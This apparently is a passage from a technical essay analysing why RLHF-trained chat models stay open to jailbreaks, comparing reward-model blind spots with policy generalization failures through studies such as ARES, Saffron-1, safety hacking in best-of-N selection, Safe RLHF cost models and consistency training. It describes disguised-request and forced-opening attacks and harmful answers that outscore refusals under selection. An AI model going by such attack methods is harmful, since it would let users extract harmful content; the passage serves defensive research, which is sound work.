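A reward score can also depend on the earlier turns of a conversation. *Llama 2* (2023) describes reward models that read those turns along with the final prompt and answer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the earlier turns, the score of the final answer moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models. An investigator studying a jailbreak spread over several messages therefore needs the whole conversation.

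Small technical differences can also have large effects. Removing the end marker reduced the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one. Software that cuts off the end of inputs over a length limit could drop the harmful part of an answer to a long jailbreak prompt.

A check of the reward should use the same input that training used, which is not always the disguised prompt. Cao and colleagues gave their reward classifier the plain request, so anyone checking the reward in that training run should do the same.

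### The same version

Developers retrain reward models, often on the failures they have just found. Liang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune their reward model on answers it had scored too highly. An investigator who scored an old jailbreak with the repaired model would probably see a low score and blame the policy, even though the earlier model had scored the harmful answer highly.

Even a copy trained in the same way is an uncertain substitute for the original reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski lost the weights of some of their small reward models after scoring, so they retrained copies with the same settings. The copies disagreed with the originals on 15% to 19% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Those pairs differed in general helpfulness, and copies would probably agree more often with the originals when comparing a refusal with a clearly harmful answer. For a jailbreak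 with a small margin, the question could be impossible to settle without the original reward model.

A score from a public reward model is even weaker evidence. Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a finished chat model, with a reward model from Skywork. Their test shows whether a system combining the two would catch a harmful answer, but it can't explain behavior the chat model had already learned.

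### What a valid low score leaves open

If an investigator meets all these conditions and finds that the policy's harmful answers score well below its refusals, the reward model has no blind spot for those answers. The policy may instead have failed because training never covered such prompts, because every sampled answer had an advantage of zero, or because the KL penalty kept the policy too close to the reference model.

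A blind spot on similar prompts could also be responsible. Imagine that the cinema's reward model correctly penalises the story about the projectionist. During training, though, many customers asked for stories in which a grandmother remembers a film, and the reward model scored those spoilers above refusals. The policy learned to reveal endings in stories, including the one about the projectionist. It generalised as expected, and the fault lay in scores that the investigator never checked. This is plausible given results like those for InternLM2 20B, which preferred the refusal 88% of the time under one template and 32% under another.

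A developer with full records could separate these explanations with five further observations:

1. Run the jailbreak on saved copies of the policy from before and after each stage of training. If the policy refused after preference training but complied after a later stage, the later stage undid the refusal.
2. Search the policy's training prompts for similar disguises, including any prompts that the developers filtered out. If there are none, the problem is missing coverage.
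3. If there are similar prompts, read the logged answers and their total rewards. Harmful answers that outscored refusals point to a blind spot on those prompts. Groups in which every answer was harmful and earned the same reward point to a lost training signal.
4. If the logs contain refusals with higher rewards, test the finished policy on the same training prompts. If it refuses them but still answers the jailbreak, this is a policy generalization failure in the strict sense.
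5. If it answers those training prompts harmfully too, calculate how strongly the reference model favoured the harmful answers. When the logarithm of those odds is greater than the margin divided by β, even ideal training would have left the harmful answer more likely. When it is smaller, training stopped short of its optimum.

Without logs, an investigator can partly reconstruct the third observation by sampling answers from the reference model, the model that training started from, and scoring them. If 200 answers to a similar prompt include no refusals, the reference model probably refuses less than 1.5% of the time. At that rate, at least 88% of groups of eight answers would contain no refusal for training to reward. This estimate is most reliable for the start of training, because training on other prompts may have made the policy more likely to refuse prompts like this one.

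## Whether the reward model can pick out the safe answer

In direct scoring, the investigator chooses which answers to compare. In best-of-N selection, the policy answers the jailbreak prompt N times, the reward model picks the answer it scores highest, and a judge checks whether that answer is safe. If it is, the reward model ranked it above every harmful answer in the sample, so its scores were a usable signal on that prompt.

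Because this test skips policy training, missing coverage, tied scores and a strong KL penalty can't affect which answer the reward model picks. They can still affect which answers the policy produces, so there are three possible results:

- The samples include a safe answer and the reward model picks it. The cause of the jailbreak probably lies in the policy or its training.
- The samples include a safe answer but the reward model picks a harmful one. The reward model has misjudged at least one answer.
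- Every sample is harmful. The reward model had nothing safe to find, so the test doesn't show whether it would have recognised a safe answer.

An investigator who checks only the winning answer can't tell the second result from the third.

Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a lone refusal has to score higher than every harmful answer in the sample. Suppose a policy produces one refusal and 31 harmful answers, and the reward model scores the refusal above any given harmful answer 97% of the time. If its errors were independent, the refusal would get the highest score only 39% of the time (0.97^31). Real errors are probably correlated, but a reward model with good benchmark accuracy could still fail this test often. A reward model that fails might still be useful in training. A refusal with the second-highest score out of 32 would usually get a positive advantage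 in GRPO, although the harmful answer above it would get a larger one.

### Selection against a forced opening

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used selection to defend Llama 3 8B against an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer. The model wrote continuations of up to 32 tokens, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's safety classifier, scored them, ignoring the supplied words. Selection seems well suited to this attack because a model with shallow safety training rarely stops partway through a harmful answer, but selection requires only one continuation in which it does.

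Qiu and colleagues gave every defence about as much computation as best-of-N with N at 32. The table shows attack success rates on two collections of harmful prompts:

| Defence | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

The two older search methods use the safety classifier to guide the policy as it writes an answer. They did worse than best-of-32 because they call the classifier many times per answer, which leaves less computation for exploring alternatives. Saffron-1 also searches while the policy writes, but it uses a modified classifier that estimates the scores of all possible next tokens in one pass. Most estimates were within one point of the original classifier's score, on a scale from about −10 to +10.

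Saffron-1 and best-of-32 therefore relied on nearly the same safety signal, so the 17-point gap between them on HEx-PHI probably comes from how they search. On many prompts where best-of-32 failed, the policy could apparently have produced a safe continuation that the classifier would have recognised, but none of the 32 independent samples contained one. The answers were very short, however, and some that looked safe after 32 tokens might have turned harmful later.

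### What a perfect selector would leave

A perfect selector fails only when all N samples are harmful. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p, this happens with probability p^N. If every HEx-PHI prompt had a p of 0.897, the attack success rate would be 0.897^16, or about 18%, with 16 samples and about 3% with the 32 samples in this experiment.

The observed rate was 58.2%. The 3% figure is only a lower bound for a perfect selector, because prompts differ in how often they produce harmful answers, and the average of p^N is never lower than the average p raised to the power N. A perfect selector's true rate could be much higher than 3%, so the whole difference should not be attributed to the classifier.

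For example, suppose 58% of the prompts always produced harmful answers and the other 42% did so about three quarters of the time. The average harmful rate would still be about 0.897. With 32 samples per prompt, a perfect selector would almost always find a safe answer in the second group, but it would fail on the 58% in the first group because none of their samples would be safe.

The split need not be that sharp. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models an attacker's unknown chance of success on each attempt with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The paper is about attackers who need one harmful answer, but the same mathematics works for a selector that needs one safe answer. If the chance of a harmful answer varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution with parameters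 1.346 and 0.154, its average is 0.897, and a perfect selector would again fail on about 58% of prompts after 32 samples. Just over half of the prompts would produce a safe answer less than once in 100 attempts.

Under that distribution, each doubling of N would cut the failure rate by only about 10%. Saffron-1 improved at a similarly slow pace. When Qiu and colleagues increased its search width from 1 to 64, the attack success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.6%, and each doubling cut it by between 10% and 23%. This suggests that some prompts are much harder than others, but the formula doesn't strictly apply because Saffron-1's search doesn't draw independent samples.

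Finding out how much of the 58.2% was due to the classifier would require judging all 32 answers to each prompt and counting the prompts with at least one safe answer. If the classifier that selects the answers also judges them, every failure will look like a prompt with no safe answers. Qiu and colleagues do not name the judge in describing their experiments.

Different judges can give very different results on the same kind of test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers to each of a set of unmodified requests. The attack success rate was 100% when measured by keyword matching and 50% when judged by a Qwen3 model.

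### When more samples help the harmful answers

Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting a safe answer, but also the chance of getting a harmful one that the reward model overrates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study this problem in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In the systems they study, a safety filter rejects answers it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They call it safety hacking when the chosen answer is unsafe despite having passed the filter.

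They derive limits on how often this happens. For any score t, let s be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let h be the same chance for a harmful sample. Then

P(harmful answer chosen) ≥ (1 − s)^N − (1 − s − h)^N

The right-hand side is the chance that no safe answer scores above t while at least one harmful answer does. If t is the highest score a safe answer can get, s is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − h)^N. With h at 1%, a harmful answer scores highest at least 63% of the time when N is 100, and at least 99% when N is 500.

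Safe answers may also get very high scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of picking a harmful answer still approaches 100% as N grows if, above some score threshold, the expected number of safe answers approaches zero while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. The threshold can rise with N. The same result applies to plain best-of-N, which is the case where the filter lets everything through.

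High average accuracy gives little protection against this. Suppose the cinema assistant gives away the ending in only 1% of its bedtime stories, but the filter misses those spoilers and the reward model scores those stories slightly above the rest. Even if both models handle the other 99% correctly, the highest-scoring of 500 stories will almost certainly contain a spoiler. An investigator who scored a few typical answers would probably miss the problem.

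Wachi and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the extreme scores cause the effect. Harmful answers made up about 2.5% of those that passed the filter, and the errors in their reward scores varied five times as much as the errors for safe answers. The share of harmful picks rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When they made the errors vary equally for harmful and safe answers, the share fell to zero by 32 samples.

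The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. In the main test, Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers and Beaver, a public reward model, ranked those that passed. A separate HarmBench classifier labeled which of the chosen answers were harmful. Wachi and colleagues then replaced the reward model with one from Skywork. In another test, they replaced the filter with Google's ShieldGemma.

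Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they also separated the two ways in which selection can fail. The percentages below exclude prompts where no answer passed the filter:

| Filter and reward model | Harmful picks, N = 1 | Harmful picks, N = 256 | No safe answer passed (N = 256) | Harmful answer outranked a safe one (N = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
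| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With 256 samples, most failures came from the ranking, because a safe answer was nearly always available. In the ShieldGemma test, Beaver gave its top score to a harmful answer on 35% of the prompts where both safe and harmful answers had passed the filter. That rate is much higher than the error rates of leading reward models on plain safety benchmarks.

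Selection does not always become more dangerous as N grows. The Beaver and Skywork reward models ranked the same answers after the same filter, but as N grew, harmful picks increased with Beaver and decreased with Skywork. Beaver may be at a disadvantage because it comes from *Safe RLHF* and was used here without that method's cost model, so some of its errors may be weak evidence of how the combined reward would perform.

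Two other features limit what we can conclude from the experiment about jailbreaks. Wachi and colleagues do not report disguising the requests, and a disguise could change both how many answers are safe and how the safe ones rank. The filter was also judging answers from Qwen, another developer's model. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card, the filter's English training data included answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3.

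The researchers also tried a selector that limits how far it favours the highest-scoring answers, much as the KL penalty restrains the policy in training. In the simulation, a strong limit kept harmful picks at or below about 2.4% for every N. With a much weaker limit, they reached 15% at N = 8,192. Limiting the selector reduces the damage when the reward model ranks answers badly, but it can also keep the selector from making full use of a good ranking. With Skywork's reward model at N = 256, the limited selector chose harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

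### When the selector did not train the policy

Like direct scoring, a selection test can only rule out blind spots in the reward model it uses, which is usually not the one that trained the policy. Llama Guard 3 1B, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* model card. Meta released Llama 3.2 after Llama 3 8B, so this classifier can't have trained Llama 3 8B, the policy that Qiu and colleagues defended.

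Their result therefore shows only that Llama 3 8B could produce safe continuations for many of the attacked prompts and that an outside model could pick them out. It doesn't show whether the original reward model could have picked them out, and a failure by an outside model wouldn't have shown that either.

An early Anthropic experiment used the same preference model to select answers and to train models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from chat models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model against the preference model with RLHF. For another version, they sampled 16 answers from a model that had only a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The preference model picked the two least harmful answers, and the crowdworker chose the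 worse of these to continue the conversation.

The selection versions were the hardest to attack at every size, although they tended to be evasive. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the selection versions showed no clear trend with size. At first glance, the selection versions' greater resistance suggests that the preference model's signal was good enough to prevent some harmful answers that RLHF training did not.

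Ganguli and colleagues based the ranking on harmlessness scores from a preference model, which favors answers that a preference model selected. The 16 samples also came from the prompted model, so they don't show whether the preference model could have picked out safe answers from the RLHF policy. To test that, the researchers would have had to sample from the RLHF policy on the prompts where it failed, have the preference model choose among the samples, and have people judge them all.

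## What happens when the reward model or the policy is repaired alone

A selection test leaves the policy as it is. In a repair experiment, developers change one part of the system, train the policy again and check whether the jailbreaks stop. A complete experiment needs four versions of the policy, because the reward model and the training prompts can each be old or new:

| | Old training prompts | New training prompts that include jailbreaks |
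|---|---|---|
| **Old reward model** | The original system | Tests whether the old scores could have taught the policy to refuse |
| **Repaired reward model** | Tests whether errors in the old scores did damage during the original training | Full repair |

Repairing the reward model affects the policy only if developers then retrain the policy against it. Without retraining, the policy would give the same harmful answers as before.

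Training on new prompts with the old reward model is an especially useful test of whether blind spots caused most jailbreaks. If they did, the negative margins should make this repair fail or even backfire.

### Three types of failure in ARES

Liang and colleagues come fairly close to this design with ARES, which searches a system for failures and then repairs them. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes attack prompts, along with one harmful and one safe answer to each. The policy answers the prompt, and another language model judges its answer on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared answers. The results sort failures into three types:

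- **Type A:** the policy answers safely, but the reward model gives the prepared harmful answer a high score.
- **Type B:** the policy answers harmfully, and the reward model gives that answer a low score.
- **Type C:** the policy answers harmfully, and the reward model gives that answer a high score.

The definitions of types B and C refer to the policy's own answer, but the scoring step Liang and colleagues describe uses the prepared pair.

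Examples of types A and C become new comparisons that train the reward model to prefer the safe answer. Prompts of types B and C are added to the training set for the policy, which is then trained using the repaired reward model. Both training sets also include general helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset that discourages refusals of harmless requests.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was a Skywork model with about 4 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues first trained the policy with some ordinary RLHF on helpfulness data, with no explicit safety goal. The search then collected 4,000 examples, and 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure.

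The safety score is the share of answers that the judge scored 0, which requires a complete refusal, so an answer that engages even vaguely with a harmful request counts as unsafe. To check the judge, three security researchers independently labelled 100 answers from the search. They agreed with all of its safe verdicts and, on average, 96% of its unsafe ones. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the safe verdicts and 97% of the unsafe ones. The judge therefore seems reliable on answers from the search, but the check didn't cover the benchmarks that produced the final results.

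### How much the policy repair achieved

Liang and colleagues also trained a policy on ARES prompts using the original reward model. The table compares this policy with the other versions on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The last column shows how often each version wrongly refused harmless prompts.

| Version | HarmBench, safe | StrongREJECT, safe | Harmless prompts refused |
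|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 66% | 76% | 11% |
| After helpfulness training | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| Policy repaired, old reward model | 86% | 94% | 9% |
| Both repaired, general safety data | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| Both repaired, ARES data | 95% | 97% | 10% |

Repairing the policy alone produced 11 of the 20 points gained over the helpfulness-trained model on HarmBench and 15 of the 18 on StrongREJECT. This did not make the policy much more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

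In Liang and colleagues' own experiment, training against the unrepaired reward model made the policy considerably safer. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that both repairs are essential, and with their argument that an unrepaired reward model "would continue to reinforce unsafe behaviors". Training against it with attack prompts from three earlier automated methods also made the policy considerably safer, with safety rates of 81% to 83% on HarmBench and 87% to 92% on StrongREJECT. The unrepaired reward model must have ranked enough answers correctly to teach the policy to refuse many harmful requests.

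Their claim has more support when we count the failures that remained. On HarmBench, the unsafe share fell from 25% to 14% with the policy repair and to 5% with both repairs, so repairing both left almost two thirds fewer failures than repairing the policy alone. On StrongREJECT, it left half as many. Repairing the reward model may well be necessary to get close to zero failures, but the policy improved a great deal without it.

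The difference between the last two repairs has other possible explanations as well:

- **Amount of data.** The policy-only repair used 3,000 attack prompts and the full repair used 4,000 examples. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the full repair reached 91% on HarmBench with only 2,000.
- **Choice of data.** ARES favours the kinds of attack that have already worked. When Liang and colleagues sampled attacks uniformly instead, the full repair reached only 88% on HarmBench and 91% on StrongREJECT. The second figure is below the 94% from the policy-only repair, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the reward model repair.
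- **Starting point.** Liang and colleagues don't say which version of the policy they used for the policy-only repair. If they started from the original chat model, that repair accounts for 20 of 29 points on HarmBench and 18 of 21 on StrongREJECT, which is still more than half.

The experiment also did not test repairing only the reward model, so one of the four combinations is missing. It used one small policy and one reward model, which may not be typical.

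It's also unclear how far these results apply to jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues describe both benchmarks as tests of unfamiliar jailbreak styles, but they don't name any attack applied to the requests, so the scores may mostly reflect plain requests. On another test set, RedTeam, the full repair raised the share of safe responses from 28% to 96%, compared with 67% with general safety data. They don't report a result for repairing the policy alone on that set, where repairing the reward model might have mattered more.

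### What changed in the reward model

The Skywork reward model was already fairly good at safety, which helps explain why the policy could learn from it. On RewardBench, its average safety accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6% after the repair. Most of the improvement came from DoNotAnswer, a set of questions a chat model should decline, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. On the three other sets that call for a refusal, the reward model had scored at least 95.5% before the repair.

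The old reward model ranked the wrong answer first on about one in five DoNotAnswer questions, and the repair reduced this to about one in twenty. Accuracy on harmless requests fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%. These comparisons come from an outside benchmark, so the repair evidently worked beyond the attack prompts used to make it.

This shows that the reward model improved, but not how much of the policy's improvement resulted from that. The best evidence would be separate results for type B and type C prompts. If the classification identifies causes correctly, policy training with the old reward model should fix type B failures and leave most type C failures in place. Liang and colleagues don't report how many failures belonged to each type or how each repair affected each type.

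Even that comparison would need care, because training with the old reward model might fix some type C failures. The old model gave the policy's harmful answer a high score, but it might give a refusal an even higher one. The policy could also learn to refuse type B prompts and extend the refusals to similar type C prompts. Either way, the policy would improve on prompts where ARES had recorded a reward model error.

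After the full repair, Liang and colleagues ran the search again and found failures in only 4.3% of attempts. They judged many of these failures ambiguous, with no clear line between a helpful answer and a harmful one. They did not run the search on the policy trained with the old reward model. Doing so would have shown whether the failures left by a policy-only repair were mostly of type C.

### Swapping the cost model and the objective

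Pandit and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They started with *Safe RLHF*, which combines a helpfulness reward with a cost model that scores harm, and tested it unchanged, with a new cost model, with a new training objective, and with both.

The new cost model learned only from labels marking single answers as safe or unsafe, whereas the old one also learned from comparisons. The new objective uses a threshold and a fixed weight on the cost instead of adjusting the weight during training, as the old one does.

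Pandit and colleagues tested the four policies on JailbreakBench, a public collection with 20 prompts in each of ten categories of harm. Each policy answered each of the 200 prompts once. People and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, then labelled the answers.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
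| Old | New | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Old | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | New | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and making both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Changing the objective added 10.5 points and changing the cost model added 14.0, so adding the gains would predict 81.5% for both, but the actual figure was 91.5%. A repeat on prompts from Pandit and colleagues' own dataset showed the same pattern, with safe shares of 64.0%, 70.3%, 75.3% and 93.6%.

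Because the two changes reinforce each other, the share of the improvement attributed to the cost model depends on which objective it is measured under. Replacing the cost model added 14.0 points under the old objective and 24.0 under the new one, which are 41% and 70% of the total gain. Similarly, the missing cell in ARES makes it impossible to know how much repairing the reward model alone would have achieved.

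The experiment also can't show which change mattered more. The results of making each change alone differ by 3.5 points, or seven prompts out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. The new cost model also had an advantage because its dataset included 200 prompts modelled on JailbreakBench.

Both changes alter the reward signal, one through the scores and the other through how training uses them, so they should not be read as a reward repair and a policy repair. The policy learns to increase helpfulness minus weighted cost, and the objective determines the weight. The second row shows that the same cost model can produce a safer policy when training applies its scores differently, which supports the view that the procedure connecting the cost model to the policy can be at fault.

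Another test by Pandit and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Using the new cost model, they compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. Many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed in the unsafe region with the varying weight, but none did with the fixed weight, which also greatly reduced helpfulness. They scored the answers with their own cost model, so people might have judged some of them differently.

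### A better cost model without a clear blind spot

The gain from the new cost model does not show that the old one had blind spots. When Pandit and colleagues ran the old cost model on 1,000 labelled answers, it flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A cost model of the new kind, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged only 22 safe answers but missed 8 unsafe ones.

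On this test, the old cost model treated nearly everything as harmful rather than missing harm. It could still have ranked the answers correctly, with higher costs for the harmful ones than for the safe ones. But if a refusal and a harmful answer both get high costs, the difference between them may be too small to have much effect in training.

Suppose the old cost model assigns a cost of 0.70 to a refusal and 0.75 to a harmful answer, while the new one assigns 0.05 and 0.95 (all invented numbers). Both rank the refusal as safer, but with the same weight on cost, the new model's safety margin is 18 times as large. Replacing the old model could then make the policy much safer without correcting any misranked pairs. The two models also use different scales, since the new scores always lie between 0 and 1 and the old ones are unbounded. Swapping the cost model may therefore change how strongly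 training penalises harm, as well as which answers it penalises.

### Training the policy to ignore the disguise

Consistency training repairs the policy without using a reward model. It trains the model to respond in the same way to a plain request and a disguised version of it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this method to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model first answers the plain request, usually with a refusal. Developers then fine-tune the model to give that same answer to the disguised request.

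Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the saved answers with answers that the model writes during training. The procedure has three steps:

1. The policy answers the disguised request x′.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request x and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer.
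3. Training makes a token less likely if the policy gave it a higher probability than the frozen copy did.

For the token y_t, the quantity that training reduces is

log π(y_t | x′, earlier tokens) − log π_frozen(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

In the cinema example, the policy might give a 50% probability to the word that starts the bedtime story. The frozen copy, given the plain question about the ending, might give that word only 0.1%. The difference in log probability is log(500), or about 6.2, so training strongly discourages the word. The sum of these differences over an answer, averaged over the policy's answers, is a KL divergence. It resembles the penalty in E-RLHF, which compares the policy with the reference model's response to a safer prompt, but here no reward offsets it.

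Han and colleagues trained on just 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with disguised versions from public datasets. They then tested the models on disguised versions of 100 other requests. The table shows attack success rates:

| Model | No repair | Trained on saved answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |

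The disguises in this test came from the same kind of source as those in training, so the test doesn't show how well the repair handles new ones. For a harder test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. The attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of test requests against unrepaired models, compared with 0% against Qwen3-4B and 1% against Qwen3-8B when those models had been trained on their own answers.

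Training on saved answers did less well against these attackers, but the paper is inconsistent about how much less. Its results section gives the attackers an average success rate of 5%, with about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B. The abstract gives the defence an average success rate of 87%, which implies 13% for the attackers. The introduction reports that the attacker succeeded on 87% of the requests, which looks like the abstract's figure with the attacker and defence swapped.

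A low attack success rate can also come from general damage to the model. After training on saved answers, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on three tests of general ability and refused many more harmless requests. Its 0% attack success rate in the table is therefore poor evidence that it learned to recognise disguised harm. Training the model on its own answers preserved much more of its ability.

ARES shows the same danger on a smaller scale. When Liang and colleagues left out the data meant to prevent needless refusals, safety on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 19%. A repair that makes the policy more cautious about everything can stop jailbreaks regardless of their cause, so a repair is useful evidence about causes only if it leaves harmless requests mostly unaffected.

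### Whether a policy-only cure proves a policy-only cause

The policy produces every answer, so some change to the policy can in principle stop any jailbreak, including one that a faulty reward model caused. The success of consistency training therefore doesn't prove that the policy was the original problem.

Suppose the cinema's reward model has a blind spot for spoilers in stories, and the policy has learned from it to write such stories. The engineers then use consistency training, and the assistant now refuses to reveal spoilers in a bedtime story, as it would if asked for them plainly. Changing only the policy has fixed the assistant's behavior, but the reward model still scores the spoiler story above the refusal. If the engineers later resumed reinforcement learning on such prompts with the same reward model, the spoilers would probably return.

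One way to measure the strength of this evidence is to compare how likely the cure would be under each explanation:

P(cure | policy at fault) / P(cure | reward model at fault)

A ratio near 1 means that a repair's success is almost no evidence about the cause. Consistency training should work about equally well whether the policy or the reward model is at fault, so its ratio is close to 1. Policy training with the old reward model would tend to fail if that model had a blind spot, so its ratio should be higher. If, to use invented figures, it had an 80% chance of working when the policy was at fault and a 10% chance when the reward model was, its ratio would be 8. The 11-point gain on HarmBench in ARES is therefore better evidence about causes than the larger gains from consistency training.

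Consistency training also changes more than the policy. The frozen copy scores every token the policy generates, so it works much like a reward model. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it receives the plain request instead of the disguised one, an advantage that Cao and colleagues also gave their reward classifier. One could fairly describe either method as improving the training signal.

Han and colleagues show that these models could already refuse. Their method can only teach a model to extend behaviour it already has, and they warn that the training signal weakens if the frozen copy doesn't behave well on the plain request. A hundred requests were enough to extend refusals to disguised prompts, and the refusals held up against attackers trained to find new wordings. These results fit mismatched generalization. They would also fit a reward model blind spot that had led the policy to comply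 with disguised requests while still refusing plain ones.

A policy repair is more informative when it targets one specific defect, as Qi and colleagues' recovery training did. But even that result doesn't show why the original training failed to teach the policy to stop partway through a harmful response.

### Why reward repairs are ambiguous too

Fixing a jailbreak by changing only the reward model doesn't prove that the old one had a blind spot. In the earlier example, the reference odds were 10,000 to 1 in favour of complying, β was 0.5, and the reward model scored refusal 2.5 higher than compliance. Even ideal training left the odds at 67 to 1 in favour of complying. If a new reward model doubles the margin to 5, training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the policy becomes about twice as likely to refuse as to comply.

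Replacing the reward model might stop a jailbreak even if the old model already ranked the refusal first. This may have happened in Pandit and colleagues' experiment, where the old cost model flagged every unsafe answer in the test, but training with the new one still produced a safer policy. Before calling such a case a blind spot, an investigator needs to check whether the old model scored the unsafe answer above the refusal.

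ARES does not test repairing the reward model alone. The simplest test would be to repeat the original helpfulness training with the repaired reward model, but that training set probably contains few attack prompts, so the reward model would seldom score a harmful answer. If the policy stayed as vulnerable as before, the cause could be poor training coverage, and the result would not show that the reward model's errors were harmless.

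A better comparison would be to train two copies of the same policy on the same 4,000 ARES examples, one with the old reward model and one with the repaired model. Testing both on new attacks of types B and C would show whether the reward model repair helps mainly where ARES found a reward error. An equal improvement on both types would suggest the repair works some other way, such as by widening margins that were already positive. This would take little extra work, since Liang and colleagues' policy training took only about an hour and a half on eight GPUs.

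## How often each explanation holds

Repair experiments can show that a kind of fault exists, but not how common it is. To find that out, an investigator would have to collect many jailbreaks, compute the reward margin for each, and count how many margins are zero or negative. ARES comes close because it sorts every failure by what the policy did and how the reward model scored a harmful answer.

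### What ARES counted

In the original ARES search, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure, but Liang and colleagues don't break this figure down by type. If it includes type A failures, where the policy answered safely and only the reward model was wrong, it isn't an attack success rate either. The share of jailbreaks that involved a reward model error is the number of type C failures divided by the total number of type B and type C failures, and a pooled rate of 63.5% is compatible with almost any value for that share.

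Liang and colleagues presumably know how many failures were of each type, because the type determines which repair each failure is used in. These counts would be hard to interpret even if they were published, because the reward model apparently scored the prepared harmful answer instead of the policy's own, and the two could differ a lot. In the main experiment, the prepared answers came from an 8-billion-parameter model that had been altered so it wouldn't refuse, while the policy had 1.7 billion parameters. The reward model might therefore penalise a blunt prepared answer but approve of the policy's vaguer one.

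The search also doesn't draw prompts at random. After each success, ARES makes the same ingredients more likely to come up again by multiplying their weight by

1 + 0.2 × (harm score / 5) + 0.2 × min(reward score / 40, 1)

The last term favours prompts where the reward model gave a high score. With the maximum harm score, a reward of 20 raises the weight by 30%, compared with 20% for a reward of zero. Over thousands of attempts this would tend to push the sample towards types A and C, although a cap on each weight limits the effect. ARES samples uniformly for its first 500 rounds, so a breakdown of those rounds alone would avoid this bias.

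### Why no single share exists

Even a perfect breakdown from ARES would apply only to one policy, one reward model and one family of attacks. The share of jailbreaks that involve a blind spot depends on three rates:

- m, how often the reward model misses the harm in a harmful answer
- a, how often the policy answers harmfully on prompts where the reward model misses the harm
- b, how often the policy answers harmfully on prompts where the reward model would penalise it

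The share is then

blind-spot share = m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·b)

The table applies this to 1,000 disguised requests, with m at 5% and a at 80%. All these figures are illustrative, although 5% is in the range of leading reward models' error rates on plain safety benchmarks.

| | b = 2% | b = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the reward model misses the harm | 50 | 50 |
| Jailbreaks on those prompts | 40 | 40 |
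| Prompts where the reward model penalises the harm | 950 | 950 |
| Jailbreaks on those prompts | 19 | 380 |
| Attack success rate | 5.9% | 42% |
| **Blind-spot share** | **68%** | **10%** |

The reward model makes the same errors in both columns. The first column might describe familiar attacks that the policy has mostly learned to refuse, and the second unfamiliar ones. The two explanations account for equal numbers of jailbreaks when b is about 4.2%, so a fairly small change in the policy's reliability can change which explanation accounts for more.

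Attack studies rarely report the reward scores needed to measure b, but overall attack success rates vary at least as much as in the table. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on the same 50 requests and had a Qwen3 model judge the answers. Success rates ranged from 6% to 100% with Vicuna-7B and from 0% to 30% with Llama 2-7B. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, both plain and disguised. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the five larger ones.

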